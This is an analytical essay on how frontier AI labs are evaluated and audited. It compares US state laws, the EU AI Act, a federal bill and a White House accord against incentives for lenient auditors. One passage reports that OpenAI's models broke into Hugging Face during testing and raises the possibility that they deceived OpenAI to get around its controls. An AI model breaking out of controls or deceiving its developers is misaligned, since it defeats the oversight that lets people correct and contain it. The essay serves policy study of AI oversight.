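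For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, re-checked a random sample of their readings and, in the second year, paid them more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

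Competition among inspectors can make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The state restricted what garages could charge for a test, so they had little room to compete on price but could attract customers by being lenient. The study did not assign competitors at random, so other differences between neighbourhoods might explain part of the pattern.

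AI evaluators differ from both groups because a lab that invites in an evaluator such as METR wants the public to believe the result. A car owner just wants a certificate and doesn't care whether anyone respects the garage. METR's praise is credible only because METR also criticises, so a lab has a reason to choose a strict evaluator, at least when it expects to do well. METR also already meets one of the Gujarat reforms, since the company it examines doesn't pay it a fee.

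The labs still choose their evaluators, and almost nobody re-checks an evaluator's work. As the labs sign up more evaluators, the New York result becomes more relevant. Evaluators that charge nothing can't compete on price, but they can compete by asking for less access, accepting more redactions or writing gentler reports, and the labs can quietly favour the ones that do.

Leicht proposes separating evaluation from advocacy. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses with less of a mission, and government institutes or civil society groups would hire and direct them. Combined with random assignment and repeat tests, this would come close to the Gujarat design. It is already possible for donors to fund the central pool and for a government institute to assign evaluators at random. But in Gujarat the plants had to admit whichever auditor they were assigned, because the regulator required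 an audit, and neither donors nor a voluntary agreement can make a lab accept its assigned evaluator.

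## Laws and agreements that require testing or disclosure

A law can require every lab to accept an audit, and it can also make careful testing cheaper. Suppose an extra month of tests costs a company $20 million in wages and computing time, plus $100 million in sales lost to rivals that launch first. If every competitor has to spend the same month testing, the company still pays the $20 million but avoids most of the lost sales.

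Similarly, if every company had a duty to publish, a frank company would no longer stand out the way OpenAI did when it alone disclosed how late its outside testing came.

A law can change only behaviour that it covers and that someone checks. If companies must publish a summary of their tests but can decide how thoroughly to test, a company can comply by running a minimal test and still launch before a more careful rival. To deter violations, the penalty must also exceed what a company saves by breaking the rule.

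| Rule | Main companies covered | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over $500 million annual revenue | None required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over $500 million annual revenue | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over $500 million annual revenue | Annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
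| EU AI Act | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Commission can test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Over $5 billion revenue and $10 billion AI spending in three years | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier reporting at least twice a year | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Not law |
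| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Auditor or evaluator that works with the company | None | September 2026 |

The three state laws also impose lighter duties on smaller developers. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

### The state laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed it closely. All three states require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

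Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may encourage them to promise less. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. A company with a vague framework therefore has a lower risk of a fine than one with strict test thresholds. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

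The Illinois law is stricter about marginal risk. It excludes dangerous information that people can find elsewhere, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't discount a risk because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. The company still decides which safeguards are sufficient.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. In Illinois, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would probably not have qualified, unless officials decided that the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

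### What the Illinois auditor can do

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the company's published documents and any other material it reasonably needs. It reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's safety rules, which include the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge the quality of the framework or repeat the company's tests.

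Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would stop Faculty from auditing Anthropic, which is a business partner of Faculty's owner, Accenture. The law has none of the safeguards that made the Gujarat auditors more accurate, and a company that dislikes one year's report can hire a more lenient auditor the next.

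The company must publish the report within 30 days but may first remove trade secrets and sensitive security details. It has to explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows. State officials are entitled to see only the redacted version, so they can't use it to check whether a redaction was justified.

### European enforcement

The EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. Makers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

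A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to bring out a model's full abilities during tests and, with some exceptions, to use independent external evaluators. They must also send the Commission a model report around the time of launch, but the public may see only a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

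Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and restrict a model's sale. No other rule now in force lets anyone but the company choose who tests its model. The Act's main gap is that it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a break-in during an internal test, like the one at Hugging Face.

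The maximum fine for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million, which a company with revenue of $5 billion a year takes in in less than two hours. The EU's maximum for the same company would be about $150 million.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further than the state laws. The biggest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models that only their own staff use.

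Several of the bill's provisions address problems that independent evaluators have now. The verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes first. The company would have 14 days to say what it will do about each recommended fix, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. Most serious findings now get no documented public response, but the bill would make a missing answer a violation. Officials could also see the full report, overrule excessive redactions and order a second assessment to check the first.

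The company would still choose and pay its verifier. The department could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, which would give verifiers a reason to be strict. But the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a disaster. The standard is also loose. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite posing a serious danger.

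The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. It would also make any loss of control over a model a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt. A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is narrower. It was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, which would exclude that breach.

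The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass in its present form. As introduced, it would stop states from setting their own rules for disclosure, audits and incident reports, and its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan proposed on November 19 to let stronger state laws survive, but that the new text has not appeared. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the House leadership, is drafting a separate testing and audit bill.

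### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, about one page of voluntary commitments. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The *Hindustan Times* reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign.

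The companies agreed to four measures, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

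The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no company faces a fine for ignoring it. Each company's auditor reports to that company's board, and the published accounts mention no duty to make the findings public.

### Which parts of a test the rules reach

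The table scores each rule against the six properties of a reliable test.

| Rule | Measures real risk | Elicitation | Coverage | Timing | Candour | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | No standard | No standard | Catastrophic risks | Report due at launch | Company's own summary | Company must follow its own rules |
| SB 315 | No standard | No standard | Catastrophic risks | Report due at launch, audit yearly | Adds a redacted audit | Company must follow its own rules |
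| EU Act and Code | Partly, through the Code | Yes, through the Code | Broad | Report due around launch | Mostly to the regulator | Commission can restrict sale |
| FRONTIER bill | Verifier decides | Verifier decides | Catastrophic risks | Twice a year, not tied to launch | Officials can challenge redactions | Government can suspend a model |
| White House accord | No standard | No standard | Some named risks | No deadline | No public report | Board oversees fixes |

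American state laws mostly improve the range of risks that companies test for and how openly they report the results, and competition already helps a little with both. The laws do nothing about elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, which is where competition helps least. None of the six rules sets a minimum testing period, so a company can still cut its tests short to match a rival's launch.

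### Objections

Compliance costs weigh most heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 0.1% for one earning $5 billion. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply that its duties grow with a developer's size. The middle tier, which includes the annual audit, has a revenue threshold of only $50 million over three years, but it covers only developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI, and a company that has spent that much can afford an auditor.

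The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, not just those on frontier safety. The three state frontier laws are so similar that a company can meet most of their requirements with the same documents. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging among the states.

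None of these laws prescribes a particular test, so tests can change as models do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, and would have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The computing thresholds are a bigger problem than outdated tests, because developers can build a dangerous model with fewer operations as training methods improve, but the federal bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

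A lab that sells nothing in New York or Europe can largely ignore these laws, and anyone can run a model with public weights even after its developer stops cooperating. But the laws still bind the companies that compete most directly for American and European customers, and outsiders can test models with public weights without permission.

The Trump administration presents AI as a contest with China, and Trump has said the United States should not "stifle" AI with restrictions, according to the *Hindustan Times*'s *Self-policing, internal checks*. That objection is weak against the existing laws, because publishing a framework and reporting incidents takes little time away from development. It would be much stronger against a compulsory testing period, which would do more than any of these rules to stop companies from rushing. If Chinese labs didn't slow down too, American companies would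 lose some of their lead and the testing period would bring only part of the safety benefit.

### A proposal for stronger audits

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that private auditors with deep access to confidential information examine whole AI companies rather than single models. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse automatically when those conditions changed.

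The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take the company's word:

- **AAL-1** is the best practice of early 2026 and the recommended minimum for frontier AI. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** is the near-term goal for the leading companies. The auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company.
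- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust, but isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4**, which isn't feasible yet either, would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

This scale shows why the word "audit" in a law means little by itself. An Illinois auditor could have nearly AAL-2 access and still check only whether the company followed its own rules. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would go further and judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

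Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. A public inspector, like those in accounting, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Several contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which would gain business if audits became compulsory but would also have to answer to the inspector.
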